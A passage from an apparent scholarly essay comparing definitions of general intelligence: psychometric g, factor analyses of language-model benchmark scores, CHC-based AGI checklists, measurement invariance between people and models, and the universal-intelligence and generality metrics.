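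Conversely, a population in which nobody could do more than simple arithmetic or read more than a few words might have a very strong general factor.

If everyone's ability doubled, and every test score doubled with it, the correlations, the loadings and the share of variance due to *g* would stay the same, just as they did when everyone scored ten points higher. Factor analysis would therefore not detect even this large a change in ability.

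Real populations have changed too, though less evenly. Kovacs and Conway note that scores on abstract puzzles have risen by as much as 15 IQ points in a generation, while scores for vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by only 2 or 3 points in half a century. If these gains came from an increase in one general ability, we would expect them to be closer in size. Some *g* theorists reply that the gains are in specific abilities and not in *g*, though others dispute this. If the gains are not in *g*, a population can become much better at abstract reasoning without gaining any *g*.

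The results of Demetriou and colleagues' training study agree with the earlier finding about adults' daily performance that differences between people are a poor guide to how one person's abilities vary together. The three attention tasks had an average correlation of 0.72 between children but only 0.46 within the same child over time. For the wider set of abilities, which were measured only three times, the average was 0.39 between children and 0.03 within the same child. Measurement error probably weakens the correlations within a child, because changes are harder to measure than levels.

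The best reply from those who identify intelligence with *g* is that the example of the identical geniuses shows only a limit of factor analysis. If everyone were the same height, height would not correlate with anything, but people would still have heights. Similarly, if *g* reflects a real property of brains, every copy of the scientist has that property at the same high level. Psychologists discovered it by using factor analysis on populations that vary, but a direct measurement could find it in a single person and would also detect the doubling. Koenigshofer reports a related view from the psychologist Colin DeYoung, who thinks that *g* and general intelligence are best considered identical in practice, even though several mental capacities contribute to them.

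This reply works if there is a property to measure. Height can be defined without mentioning differences between people, and anyone can check it with a ruler. Nobody has yet identified such a property for *g*. If researchers found one, such as the efficiency of a particular brain network, the definition of intelligence would refer to that efficiency, and *g* would be evidence of how much people differ in it. The definition might not apply to an animal or machine that solved the same problems without such a network. Under sampling, mutualism or process overlap, a single person still has elements, abilities and processes that we could measure, but we would not have to call any single quantity among them *g*.

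## Psychometric measures applied to AI systems

Researchers have applied psychometrics to AI in two ways. Some run a factor analysis on the scores of many AI models, much as Spearman did with schoolchildren, to see whether models that do well on one test also do well on others. Others take the abilities listed in CHC theory and check how many of them a single model has. Only the first method measures a general factor. The second produces an average score, which it would do even if the abilities were unrelated in AI systems.

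In 2024 Gignac and Szodorai proposed that "general" in "artificial general intelligence" should refer to positive correlations between abilities, as it does in human psychology, rather than a high level of ability. By this definition, a population of weak models could show AGI, but no single model could, however capable.

### A general factor among language models

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The 12 tests covered mathematics, common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of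 the variance, compared with 40 to 50% for people.

Some of this difference comes from the tests. Half of them had 300 questions or more, and models do not get tired, so the scores contained very little measurement error. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also narrow: none measured spatial ability, and three used questions from the same collection of elementary mathematics. But Ilić and Gignac point out that even the verbal parts of the Wechsler scale, which are about as similar to each other as these tests are, correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 among people.

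The evidence for a human-like hierarchy beneath the general factor is weaker. Ilić and Gignac expected four broad abilities from CHC theory, but that model produced negative variances, which are impossible. They got an acceptable fit with one combined factor for knowledge and reading, after allowing for extra correlations between three pairs of tests.

Later analyses also found a dominant dimension, but its size varied with the tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single general factor among 156 models on ten benchmarks (standard tests for AI). In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), the first principal component accounted for 95% of the variance among ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The first component accounted for only about half of the variance in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General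 Capability + Claudiness*, which covered a much wider range of tests, including mathematics, coding, games, vision and computer use. Similar tests usually produce a stronger first component, so the 95% figure is not evidence that those ten models were unusually general.

Studies also differ on how many factors there are and what they represent. A 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues found three, and *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) settled on three different ones, including resistance to common misconceptions. *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that are too narrow. Psychologists needed decades to assemble a broad set for people, and the right set for AI may be different.

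### Release dates and model size

Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, and this alone can create a general factor, just as including people who could not follow the instructions did in the earlier example. If this year's models score two standard deviations higher than last year's on two otherwise unrelated benchmarks, and the groups are the same size, the benchmarks will correlate at 0.5 in the combined set. Age differences cause the same problem when testing children, so IQ tests compare each child with others of the same age.

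Krakauer compiled scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, although more than half of the possible scores were missing. Among the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. To remove the effect of release date, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analyzed how far each model was above or below the line. The first component then accounted for 77%, and every correlation was still positive. Progress over time therefore explains part of the general factor but probably not most of it. However, a straight line may not remove the whole trend, because scores on several benchmarks rose along a curve.

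In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models on two tests. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years of models tend to have higher correlations, since a 2025 model would outscore a 2019 one on almost any test.

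Models also differ greatly in size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the general factor found in earlier studies is largely a proxy for the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. The average rank correlation among 19 language tasks was 0.64, but it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict.

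Whether this counts against a general factor depends on what we want the factor to explain. If larger models are better at everything, size is one cause of general ability, and controlling for size removes part of what we were trying to measure. A psychologist who found that a brain property explained half of *g* would not conclude that *g* was an illusion. Size also only partly explains the general factor. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the two correlated at 0.54, and the largest gains came below about 10 billion parameters.

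Kearns's own predictions support this. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated the models' abilities from the other 18 and used those estimates to predict the best scores on that task. The predictions were more accurate than ones based on model size alone in every case, so a model's results on other tasks provide useful information beyond its size.

Kearns also reports that a model that includes size has two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance, instead of one dominant factor with 72%. But a version without size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%, so the change seems to come mainly from another adjustment, which allowed for scores flattening out near the top and bottom of a test. Splitting the variance between two factors also does not rule out a general factor, because the two can be correlated, as Thurstone's were.

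### Are models becoming more specialized?

Krakauer argues that the general factor among AI models rose and then fell. While every company was building larger models by much the same method, models improved at everything together. Companies then began to specialize, for example in models that reason at length before answering. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for the newest group.

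The newest group had only four models. With four models and four benchmarks, even unrelated scores would give a first component that explains about 60% of the variance on average, because scores from so few models usually correlate somewhat by chance. Krakauer accepts that the result for this group is only descriptive.

A better comparison uses five benchmarks and two earlier periods with seven models each. The share fell from 92% in the first period to 77% in the second. Krakauer argues that this decline must be real, because progress over time can do little to inflate the correlations among models released within a few months of each other. But the first period lasted 13 months and the second only six, so general progress could have inflated the first figure more. Some models were also approaching the maximum score on the older benchmarks, and correlations shrink when scores bunch together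 at the top.

Krakauer's other evidence is what happens after removing the first component from all five benchmarks. The remaining parts of the scores had an average correlation of −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as a sign of trade-offs hidden beneath the general factor. But the calculation would give almost this result for any set of models. The first component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average from its scores. The remainders then add up to zero for every model. With two benchmarks, they would be exact opposites and correlate at −1. With five benchmarks whose remainders have equal variance, the five variances and 20 covariances must add up to zero:

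5 + 20r = 0, so r = −0.25

The average therefore cannot show that models are specializing, though individual pairs might. After the removal, competition mathematics and graduate-level science correlated at +0.59, and school arithmetic and coding at +0.53, while school arithmetic and graduate-level science correlated at −0.80. This could reflect a real difference between models good at long reasoning and models good at routine procedures. However, Krakauer also ran a *parallel analysis*, which compares each component with those from randomly shuffled scores, and a second component never passed this test.

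Epoch AI's larger data set contains a second component that is close to the threshold. Models that score high on it are good at long computer tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". This pattern fits Anthropic's known focus on coding agents. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) similarly found that most academic subjects stayed close to a common trait, while college mathematics and physics departed from it. These results provide some evidence of specialization, but the effect is small compared with the large general one.

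### One ability or many

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor among models. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers have to work on each one. Customers want all of them, so the companies with the most money and skill improve all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

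The difference matters for predicting what a model will do outside its tests. In a deep world, a high score on the usual benchmarks is a reason to expect a good result on an unusual task, but in a contingent world it is a reason only if the developer happened to train for that task. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no model has trained on and checking whether it correlates with the rest. But outsiders do not know what the models saw in training, so they cannot tell which benchmarks would be unusual.

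Differences in training data could also produce a general factor, even if no single ability underlies it. Some models learn from more or better text than others. Twice as much text probably includes more history, algebra and computer code, so a model trained on it would tend to score higher on tests of all three. This resembles Thomson's sampling theory, with pieces of text in place of his mental elements.

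*Contamination* is a cruder version of the same effect. A benchmark's questions and answers may appear in a model's training data, and the model may memorize them. If this happened with only one benchmark, it would weaken that benchmark's correlations with the others. But if a developer is equally careless about all the benchmarks, its models will score too high on all of them. Kearns cites studies in which harmless changes, such as new names in an arithmetic problem, substantially shifted models' scores. This should not happen if the scores reflect only arithmetic.

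Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor represents intelligence or achievement. A student who has studied every subject will do well on every exam, but the results alone would not show how quickly the student could learn a new subject. Chollet raises the same objection to measuring skill, and here it applies to a whole population of models.

There is also doubt about whether models form a population. Companies build models partly to do well on known benchmarks, whereas people do not choose their abilities to do well in a psychologist's data set. Many models are also modified copies of a few originals. Ilić and Gignac got very similar results from samples of 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models, which is good evidence against the idea that near-duplicates produced the factor. But they formed the smallest sample partly by comparing the models' names, and models with different names can still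 have the same original, so the number of independent cases may be much smaller than 591.

A factor analysis can describe any specified set of models, just as it can describe the pupils of one school, but extending the result to models outside the set is risky. A single summary score is often useful for ranking models. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, lets Epoch AI compare old and new models that were never given the same tests. Small differences in rank among the top models are less reliable. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* calculated a range of plausible ranks for each of the five leading models on each of its three factors. Every range included first place, and many covered dozens or hundreds of positions.

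### A checklist of human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI with mental skills at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. They divide these skills into ten domains derived from the broad abilities of CHC theory. Each domain is worth 10 points, so a system that meets the standard in all of them scores 100%. They split each domain's points among narrower abilities. For example, general knowledge has 2 points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. Anyone can judge by hand whether a system can do the tasks, using the best tests available at the time rather than a fixed set of questions.

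| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but zero for storing long-term memories, because it could not reliably keep new information from its recent experience. These scores do not measure newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, September 2026) still used them to represent frontier AI, while noting that this was not a validated comparison of human and machine intelligence.

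The checklist covers many more systems than *g* because a tester can apply it to a single system without a comparison group. But it takes its abilities from CHC theory without the correlations used to identify them. In people, those correlations mean that an average score helps predict abilities that nobody tested. For example, someone with excellent mathematics and reasoning will very probably have at least a working long-term memory. GPT-5's results show that this inference can fail badly for an AI system. This is partly why Hendrycks and colleagues test many narrow abilities separately, and their ten scores are more informative than the total.

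CHC theory also does not determine the list of domains or their weights. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally to prioritize breadth, and they left out physical skills and touch because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but uses only five domains, one of which covers sensory and motor abilities. Some versions of CHC theory treat the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as one ability. If we merge those two domains and weight the resulting nine equally, GPT-5's score rises from 57% to 61%.

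### Penalizing uneven profiles

With an ordinary average, strength in one domain can make up for complete failure in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with no long-term memory should not get credit for generality just because it is excellent at mathematics. He proposes a family of averages that differ in how severely they penalize weak domains:

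score = (average of sᵖ)^(1/p)

Here s is the score in each domain, and p is an exponent that the tester chooses. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. When p is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which is even closer to the lowest score. Fourati's final measure is the average result over all values of p from −1 to 1.

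Suppose one system scores 50% in each of four domains, and another scores 90% in two of them and 10% in the other two. When p is 0.5, we average the square roots of the scores and square the result. For the uneven system, the square roots are 9.49 and 3.16, which average 6.32, and squaring that gives 40%.

| System | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Final measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
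| Even (50, 50, 50, 50) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Uneven (90, 90, 10, 10) | 50 | 40 | 30 | 22.5 | 18 | 31.5 |

By this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. Fourati argues that these lower figures are more realistic, partly because versions of GPT-5 scored only about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no common unit. For example, an entry in the 2026 competition scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, but that does not mean it had 91% of general intelligence.

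A more technical problem is that a single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, however good the other scores are. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a small number, but the result then depends heavily on the number chosen. For GPT-5's domain scores, replacing the zero with one-millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of about 15%. Replacing it with 1% gives about 39% and raises the final measure by about 12 percentage points. Few memory tests could reliably distinguish a score of 1% from a score of one-millionth of full marks.

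The measure can also underrate people. A deaf adult might score zero for auditory processing and perfectly in the other nine domains. The ordinary average would be 90%, but Fourati's measure would be only about 38% with the zero replaced by one-millionth, even though nobody would doubt that this person has general intelligence. A weakness should count heavily when other abilities depend on it, as learning a job depends on long-term memory. Neither the ordinary average nor a single exponent for all ten domains can distinguish such weaknesses from others.

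### Whether a test measures the same thing in people and machines

Comparing an AI model's score with a person's requires *measurement invariance*, meaning that the test measures the same thing in the same way for AI models and people. In the one-factor model, a test score depends on the test-taker's ability, the test's loading and, if the scores are not rescaled, a constant called the *intercept*. Comparing two groups' averages requires the loadings and intercepts to be the same in both groups.

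Suppose a person's expected score on a memory test is 20 + 10 × ability. A model can reread the conversation, so its expected score is 60 + 10 × ability. The test correctly ranks people against people and models against models. But if a person and a model both have an expected score of 70, the person's ability is 5 and the model's is only 1. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) concludes that direct comparisons between groups cannot be interpreted until researchers have checked for such differences. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applies the point to AGI. Psychologists standardized the tests on people, which does not establish that they are valid for machines.

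The clearest failures come from questionnaires about personality and values. *Position* (2025) uses a personality test to illustrate a lack of invariance between humans and language models. These questionnaires often include opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026) cites a study in which the correlation between the two kinds of statement ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 for people but from +0.61 to +0.81 for language models, meaning that models that agreed more with one statement also tended to agree more with its opposite. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that a factor analysis of models' answers to a standard personality questionnaire does not recover the five traits found in people.

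Tests of ability have correct answers, so a habit of agreeing matters less, but they can still work differently for people and models. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use with people. In one of them, the test-taker fills in the missing piece of a patterned grid. People get about 81% right when the patterns are pictures, but nine volunteers got 43% right on a multiple-choice version made of letters and symbols. The ten AI models did better with text than with pictures. A tester could therefore make either group look better at abstract reasoning by choosing the format.

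In another test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that cannot contain one. The 11 human volunteers scored about 90% from memory and 98% when they could see their earlier moves, so remembering was the hard part for them. The models could always see their earlier moves, yet several scored near zero on the hardest picture version. Adding a text description raised GPT-5's score from 63% to 99%, although the text contained no new information about the game. The human groups were very small, but differences this large are hard to dismiss. The same score can reflect different strengths and weaknesses.

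One reply is that strict invariance is too demanding. *GYROval* notes that a widely used values questionnaire fails the requirement even across people from different countries, and that some researchers still consider its comparisons useful. Another reply is that a poor match may be caused by the test. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends redesigning tests for computational systems before concluding that the systems lack the ability being tested.

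Hendrycks and colleagues could also reply that much of their checklist does not depend on a hidden common ability. For example, a tester needs no statistical model to compare whether a person and a machine can retell a story a day after hearing it. This reply is a good defence of the individual tasks, but it does not support concluding from success on a few of them that the machine has a memory like a person's and would therefore also remember a customer's complaint or a patient's allergy.

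## The definitions compared on the same cases

Universal intelligence, learning efficiency and the general factor usually give the same ranking when one person does far better than another on the same unfamiliar puzzles. Their rankings are more likely to differ in unusual cases, such as when someone has skill without learning or ability without effort.

### Look-up tables and test-passing programs

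Ned Block's machine holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a stored table. A table with a high universal intelligence score would have to cover far more than conversation. If an agent receives one of ten possible combinations of observation and reward at each step, storing an action for every possible history of up to 20 steps takes more than 10²⁰ entries. Such a table would seem to learn. In the coin-guessing game, its entry for a history with mostly heads would be "guess two", because whoever filled in the table worked out in advance what a good learner would do.

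Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional" and accept that this table would be intelligent. They give a similar answer to the philosopher John Searle, who imagined someone answering questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language. They argue that if understanding improves performance in any well-defined situation, their measure includes that situation and so partly measures understanding. They see no practical reason to ask about understanding that never affects performance.

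Chollet's formula gives the table a score close to zero because the table contains the solutions from the start. But a tester has to know this already to score it correctly, because from the outside the table behaves exactly like a system that learns quickly. This is a serious practical problem when a company keeps its system's design and training data secret.

The table could also get a top score on any IQ test. Anyone who takes Boring's definition literally must therefore call the table intelligent. Someone who identifies *g* with an efficient brain network can reply that it has no such network.

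In the Turing test, a machine must pass for a human in typed conversation. Legg and Hutter report that David Dowe suggested also requiring the machine to have a compressed representation of the subject, which would exclude a lookup table. This is a good requirement, because a short program that copes with a huge number of situations cannot have stored a separate answer for each.

People may resist calling the table intelligent partly because they assume it would do badly on other tasks. *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* describes experiments that show people a single example of an agent's behaviour and test whether seeing its algorithm changes their estimates of how well it would do on other tasks. A low estimate would be sensible for a real look-up table, which usually fails as soon as the questions change, but Block's machine is assumed to have an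 answer for every conversation.

In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program with about 960 lines of code and a list of some 25,000 words that scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. Universal intelligence gives such a program a low score on any ordinary reference machine, because it might earn some reward in environments that resemble number series but very little elsewhere. Chollet's formula gives it almost no credit, because the programmers supplied the solutions.

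The program is a bigger problem for *Psychometric AI*, an approach that Bringsjord and Schimanski proposed in the same year. By their definition, an agent is intelligent if and only if it does extremely well on every accepted intelligence test for humans. They later added tests of creativity and mechanical ability. Sanghi and Dowe's program does not meet this standard, since it beat the average on only some tests, but a larger collection of routines might. Legg and Hutter object that IQ tests rely on the assumption that the test-taker is not such a collection. They also point out that the tests are centred on humans, and that including more kinds of test brings back the question of what to test for.

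Psychologists can reject the program's score because nobody has shown that the tests measure the same thing in programs as in people. This objection is sound, but it means we can learn little about a machine's intelligence from an IQ score alone.

### A lone alien and a bored child

If a single alien landed on Earth, nobody could find a general factor among aliens by testing it. We could give it human tests and place it on the human scale, but it would be hard to check what the score meant. Psychologists can check a children's IQ test by seeing whether it predicts success at school. Legg and Hutter point out that tests of animals often have no such clear measure of success to predict, and that if the measure were number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

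Chollet's requirement of shared tasks and shared priors makes the alien hard to assess. If it evolved in a dense liquid, it might be born knowing a lot about currents and nothing about solid objects. It would learn slowly on Chollet's grid puzzles, which assume some knowledge of objects, even if it learned very quickly in its own environment. A fair comparison would need tasks for which people and the alien had similar preparation.

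Universal intelligence does not require a comparison group or any knowledge of the alien's priors. The tester still needs signals that the alien can sense and a reward that it wants. The ranking also depends on the choice of reference machine, since an alien tester might use a very different one and reverse the order of the alien and a human.

Suppose an able child finds an IQ test boring and ticks answers at random. The child will get a low score, though most people would call the child uninterested rather than unintelligent. Chollet's formula counts only training that brings the learner to the required skill, so a child who never tries scores zero. An agent that ignores rewards also gets a low score for universal intelligence.

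Psychologists can call the result a bad measurement of an ability the child still has. Legg and Hutter can't give this reply, because they score a policy, and ticking at random is a bad policy. A tester could offer the child sweets for correct answers. But that would test the child in an environment chosen to suit the child's wants, whereas universal intelligence covers environments with every kind of computable goal.

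### Money and bodies

Under Legg and Hutter's formula, having a billion dollars does not in itself make a person more intelligent. The money is part of the environment, and a person brings only a policy to each environment in the sum. If the person spends some of the money on education and makes better decisions as a result, the policy changes and the score can rise. On a loose reading of Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition, the money itself would make its owner more intelligent, because it would help almost anyone achieve their goals in most places on Earth.

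Money does not directly help with a vocabulary test or an unfamiliar game either, unless the rules allow the player to hire someone. Charm is harder to classify, because knowing what to say to people is part of a policy, but a pleasant face is part of the environment. Tools are harder still, because a notebook or a phone can store part of what a person would otherwise have to remember, similar to how a harness works for a language model.

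The formula also treats an agent's body as part of its environment. The agent sends instructions, and muscles or motors carry them out. A robot with legs and a robot with wheels have the same universal intelligence if they have the same policy, even though only the one with legs can climb stairs.

Psychologists also try to separate intelligence from the body and senses. David Wechsler added nonverbal tasks to his tests because he thought Binet's test put deaf people and people tested in a second language at a disadvantage. The *coffee test* for AGI does not separate them. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes this test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Passing would be good evidence of intelligence, but a brilliant person who could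 not move would fail.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that intelligence requires a body. *On the universal definition of intelligence* avoids this objection by considering only AI agents with humanlike senses and movement. This restriction makes comparisons with people easier, but it excludes most of the systems people now want to compare.

### Coverage and adequacy

The table compares the three definitions by what they cover and how well they do as definitions.

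| | Universal intelligence | Learning efficiency | General factor (*g*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | Any agent that chooses actions | Any learner whose priors and training the tester knows | A population of models, but not one alone |
| Animals | Yes, with a suitable reward | Yes, with tasks that suit the species | Yes, with enough animals and tasks |
| Individuals | Yes | Yes | Only relative to a group |
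| Abilities | Anything that earns reward in computable environments | Learning new tasks of a chosen kind | Whatever the tests share and the group varies in |
| Correct ranking | Low for test-passing programs, high for a vast look-up table | Low for both, but ignores mastery that came from built-in knowledge | Good among people, unreliable for machines |
| Arbitrary choices | Reference machine | Tasks, their values and required skill levels | Tests, population and factor model |
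| Measurability | Rough approximations | Substitutes such as counting actions | Good for people |

Legg and Hutter made a similar comparison of their own measure and ten other proposals, using 12 properties, including whether a test covers a wide range of intelligence, is objective and is practical. They warned that some of their ratings were debatable. Most of the properties concern coverage, precision or convenience. Only validity is directly about whether a test captures intelligence rather than something related to it, so a definition could do well on nearly the whole list and still define the wrong thing.

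According to *On the universal definition of intelligence*, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap found that people in a dispute about the word "probability" were using it for two different concepts: how strongly evidence supports a claim, and how often something happens in the long run. He concluded that no broader concept covered both. "General intelligence" may be a similar case, since one definition describes an agent's success across environments and the other describes a pattern of differences between people.

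*On the universal definition of intelligence* proposes that intelligence is the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. This definition is meant to apply to people, animals and machines, so that "more intelligent" means the same thing whether we are comparing two people or two AI agents. But someone still has to decide what counts as a benefit and which predictions matter, much as Legg and Hutter had to choose rewards and weights.

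### A capacity for novel goals

Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, propose matching definitions for psychology and computer science. They define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" by perceiving and thinking, and artificial intelligence as the same capacity in an artificial system that uses algorithms. To measure either, they recommend standardized tasks that are new to the test-taker and have objectively correct answers.

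The words "maximal capacity" separate what people can do from what they usually do. Gignac and Szodorai report a correlation of only about 0.45 between intelligence and how much people typically engage in intellectual activity. Their definition therefore gives the right answer about the bored child, though testing the child still requires persuading them to try.

The word "novel" separates intelligence from achievement and expertise, which involve familiar problems. Gignac and Szodorai criticize Legg and Hutter for not requiring novelty, and Chollet for basing intelligence on learning, which they regard as only one of its many parts. The first criticism is only partly fair, since the agent in Legg and Hutter's formula is not told which environment it is in. But the agent can still have stored solutions, so the formula does not guarantee that a problem is new to it.

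Novelty is also hard to define for a program. The first IQ test that Sanghi and Dowe's program took was new to the program, but its programmers knew what kinds of question to expect. A novelty requirement therefore has to demand tasks that are new to the developers as well, as Chollet recommends. Even for people, not all of Gignac and Szodorai's own examples meet the requirement. They illustrate objective scoring with a question about the meaning of "ambiguous", which hardly anyone could answer without having met the word before.

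In 2024 Gignac and Szodorai concluded that AI systems had shown achievement and perhaps expertise, but that there was far less evidence of intelligence. GPT-6 Astra's later results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are much better evidence of intelligence in their sense.

Their proposal does not merge the psychometric and reward-based accounts. They define intelligence as an individual's capacity but still reserve the word "general" for correlations across a population. The alien, which is neither human nor artificial, would also need its own definition.

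### Separating capability from generality

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues offer a different combination. They use the difficulty of test questions, as psychologists do, but score each agent separately. Let ψ(h) be the share of problems of difficulty h that an agent solves. *Capability*, written Ψ, is the area under a graph of ψ, so it rises with every success. *Spread*, written S, shows how far the agent's successes are from a pattern in which it solves every problem up to some difficulty and none beyond it:

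Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

*Generality* is 1/S, so a smaller spread means greater generality. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also rescale it to run from −1 to 1. Suppose that difficulty runs from 0 to 10:

| Agent | Problems solved | Capability | Spread | Rescaled generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | All up to difficulty 5, none above | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Erratic agent | Half at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0 |
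| Savant | None up to difficulty 5, all above | 5 | 7.1 | −1 |
| Beginner | All up to difficulty 2, none above | 2 | 0 | 1 |

For the savant, the integral of h from 5 to 10 is 37.5. Doubling it and subtracting 5² gives 50, and the square root of 50 is about 7.1. If the problems are spread evenly over the range, the generalist, the erratic agent and the savant all solve half of them, so an ordinary average would not distinguish them. But we could predict the generalist's result on a new problem from its difficulty alone, while our predictions for the erratic agent would be no better than chance.

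*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) uses a pair of agents like the generalist and the beginner to show that equally general agents can differ greatly in capability. Under its formula, even a stone is perfectly general, because an agent that solves nothing has a spread of zero. In *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, Hernández-Orallo (2019) accepts a similar consequence, that an agent which fails at everything is completely general. Generality is therefore worth having only together with capability.

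In a case like the test-passing program, the metric revealed a weakness that a total score would have hidden. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 48 people with 12 programs at filling in missing letters in a series. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series that fit this pattern but missed easy ones with other patterns.

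The results depend on how the tester measures difficulty. In another comparison, 419 programs classified iris flowers by species. On one scale, a flower was difficult if the flowers most like it belonged to other species. On the other, its difficulty was the number of conditions a decision tree needed to classify it. The most general program differed between the two scales, and so did the most capable one. The choice of scale therefore matters much as the choice of reference machine does for universal intelligence.

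*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) argues that evaluators need only generality of this kind, and that assuming a hidden "intelligence" adds nothing to the observed results. It also says these measures stay stable when the mix of tasks changes. This is an advantage over a plain average, which rises whenever a tester adds easy questions. But the iris results show that this stability depends on keeping the same scale of difficulty.

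### Universal intelligence and the general factor

We cannot predict a general factor from one agent's universal intelligence score, because *g* requires a population whose members differ. Nor can we predict one from a population's high average score. Suppose half the agents earn 0.99 in one group of environments and 0.95 in another, and the other half do the reverse. All the agents do extremely well, but their scores in the two groups of environments have a correlation of −1. A population of very weak agents can also have a strong general factor, as in the earlier example where nobody could do more than simple arithmetic.

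*Differences* in overall performance are more closely related to *g*. Suppose we rescale N tasks so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across agents, and let r be the average correlation between tasks. The variance of the agents' average scores is then

(1 + (N − 1)r) / N

If scores on each task are rescaled to have a variance of 1 and there are many tasks, the variance of agents' average scores is close to the average correlation between tasks. Agents can therefore differ greatly in their average scores only if the tasks correlate positively on average. Universal intelligence does not rescale scores, and it gives some environments far more weight than others, so universal intelligence scores could vary widely across a population because of one heavily weighted environment, even without a general factor.

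Hernández-Orallo (2019) looked for positive correlations between tasks in the scores of artificial agents. The first data set covered 23 programs in a 2015 competition for general video game playing, with 49 games of five levels each. The competition was meant to encourage generality, but the programs were mostly specialists. The average correlation among the 245 tasks was only 0.106, and about 58% of the correlations were positive. The variance of the programs' average scores was 0.110, as the formula predicts.

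The second experiment used 400 randomly generated programs in 256 tiny worlds. Each world was a row of 21 cells containing 0s and 1s, which changed according to a fixed rule. A program could move along the row and alter cells, and it earned reward for having 1s nearby. The average correlation between worlds was 0.125. But a program that wrote 1s would do well in many worlds, even if it couldn't respond to anything. Hernández-Orallo then reversed the goal in half of the worlds and let a new set of programs observe their rewards. The average correlation fell to 0.004.

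This suggests that the small general factor came mostly from the shared goal rather than a shared ability. It also supports Legg and Veness's decision to pair each environment with one that reverses its rewards. But random programs are a poor guide to systems that companies have trained, and large language models have a strong general factor.

Individuals can also be general in a population without a strong *g*. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 23 mazes to 496 people, and no factor accounted for more than 12.3% of the variance in the results. Some people were still very general, in the sense that they solved the mazes up to a certain difficulty and failed beyond it.

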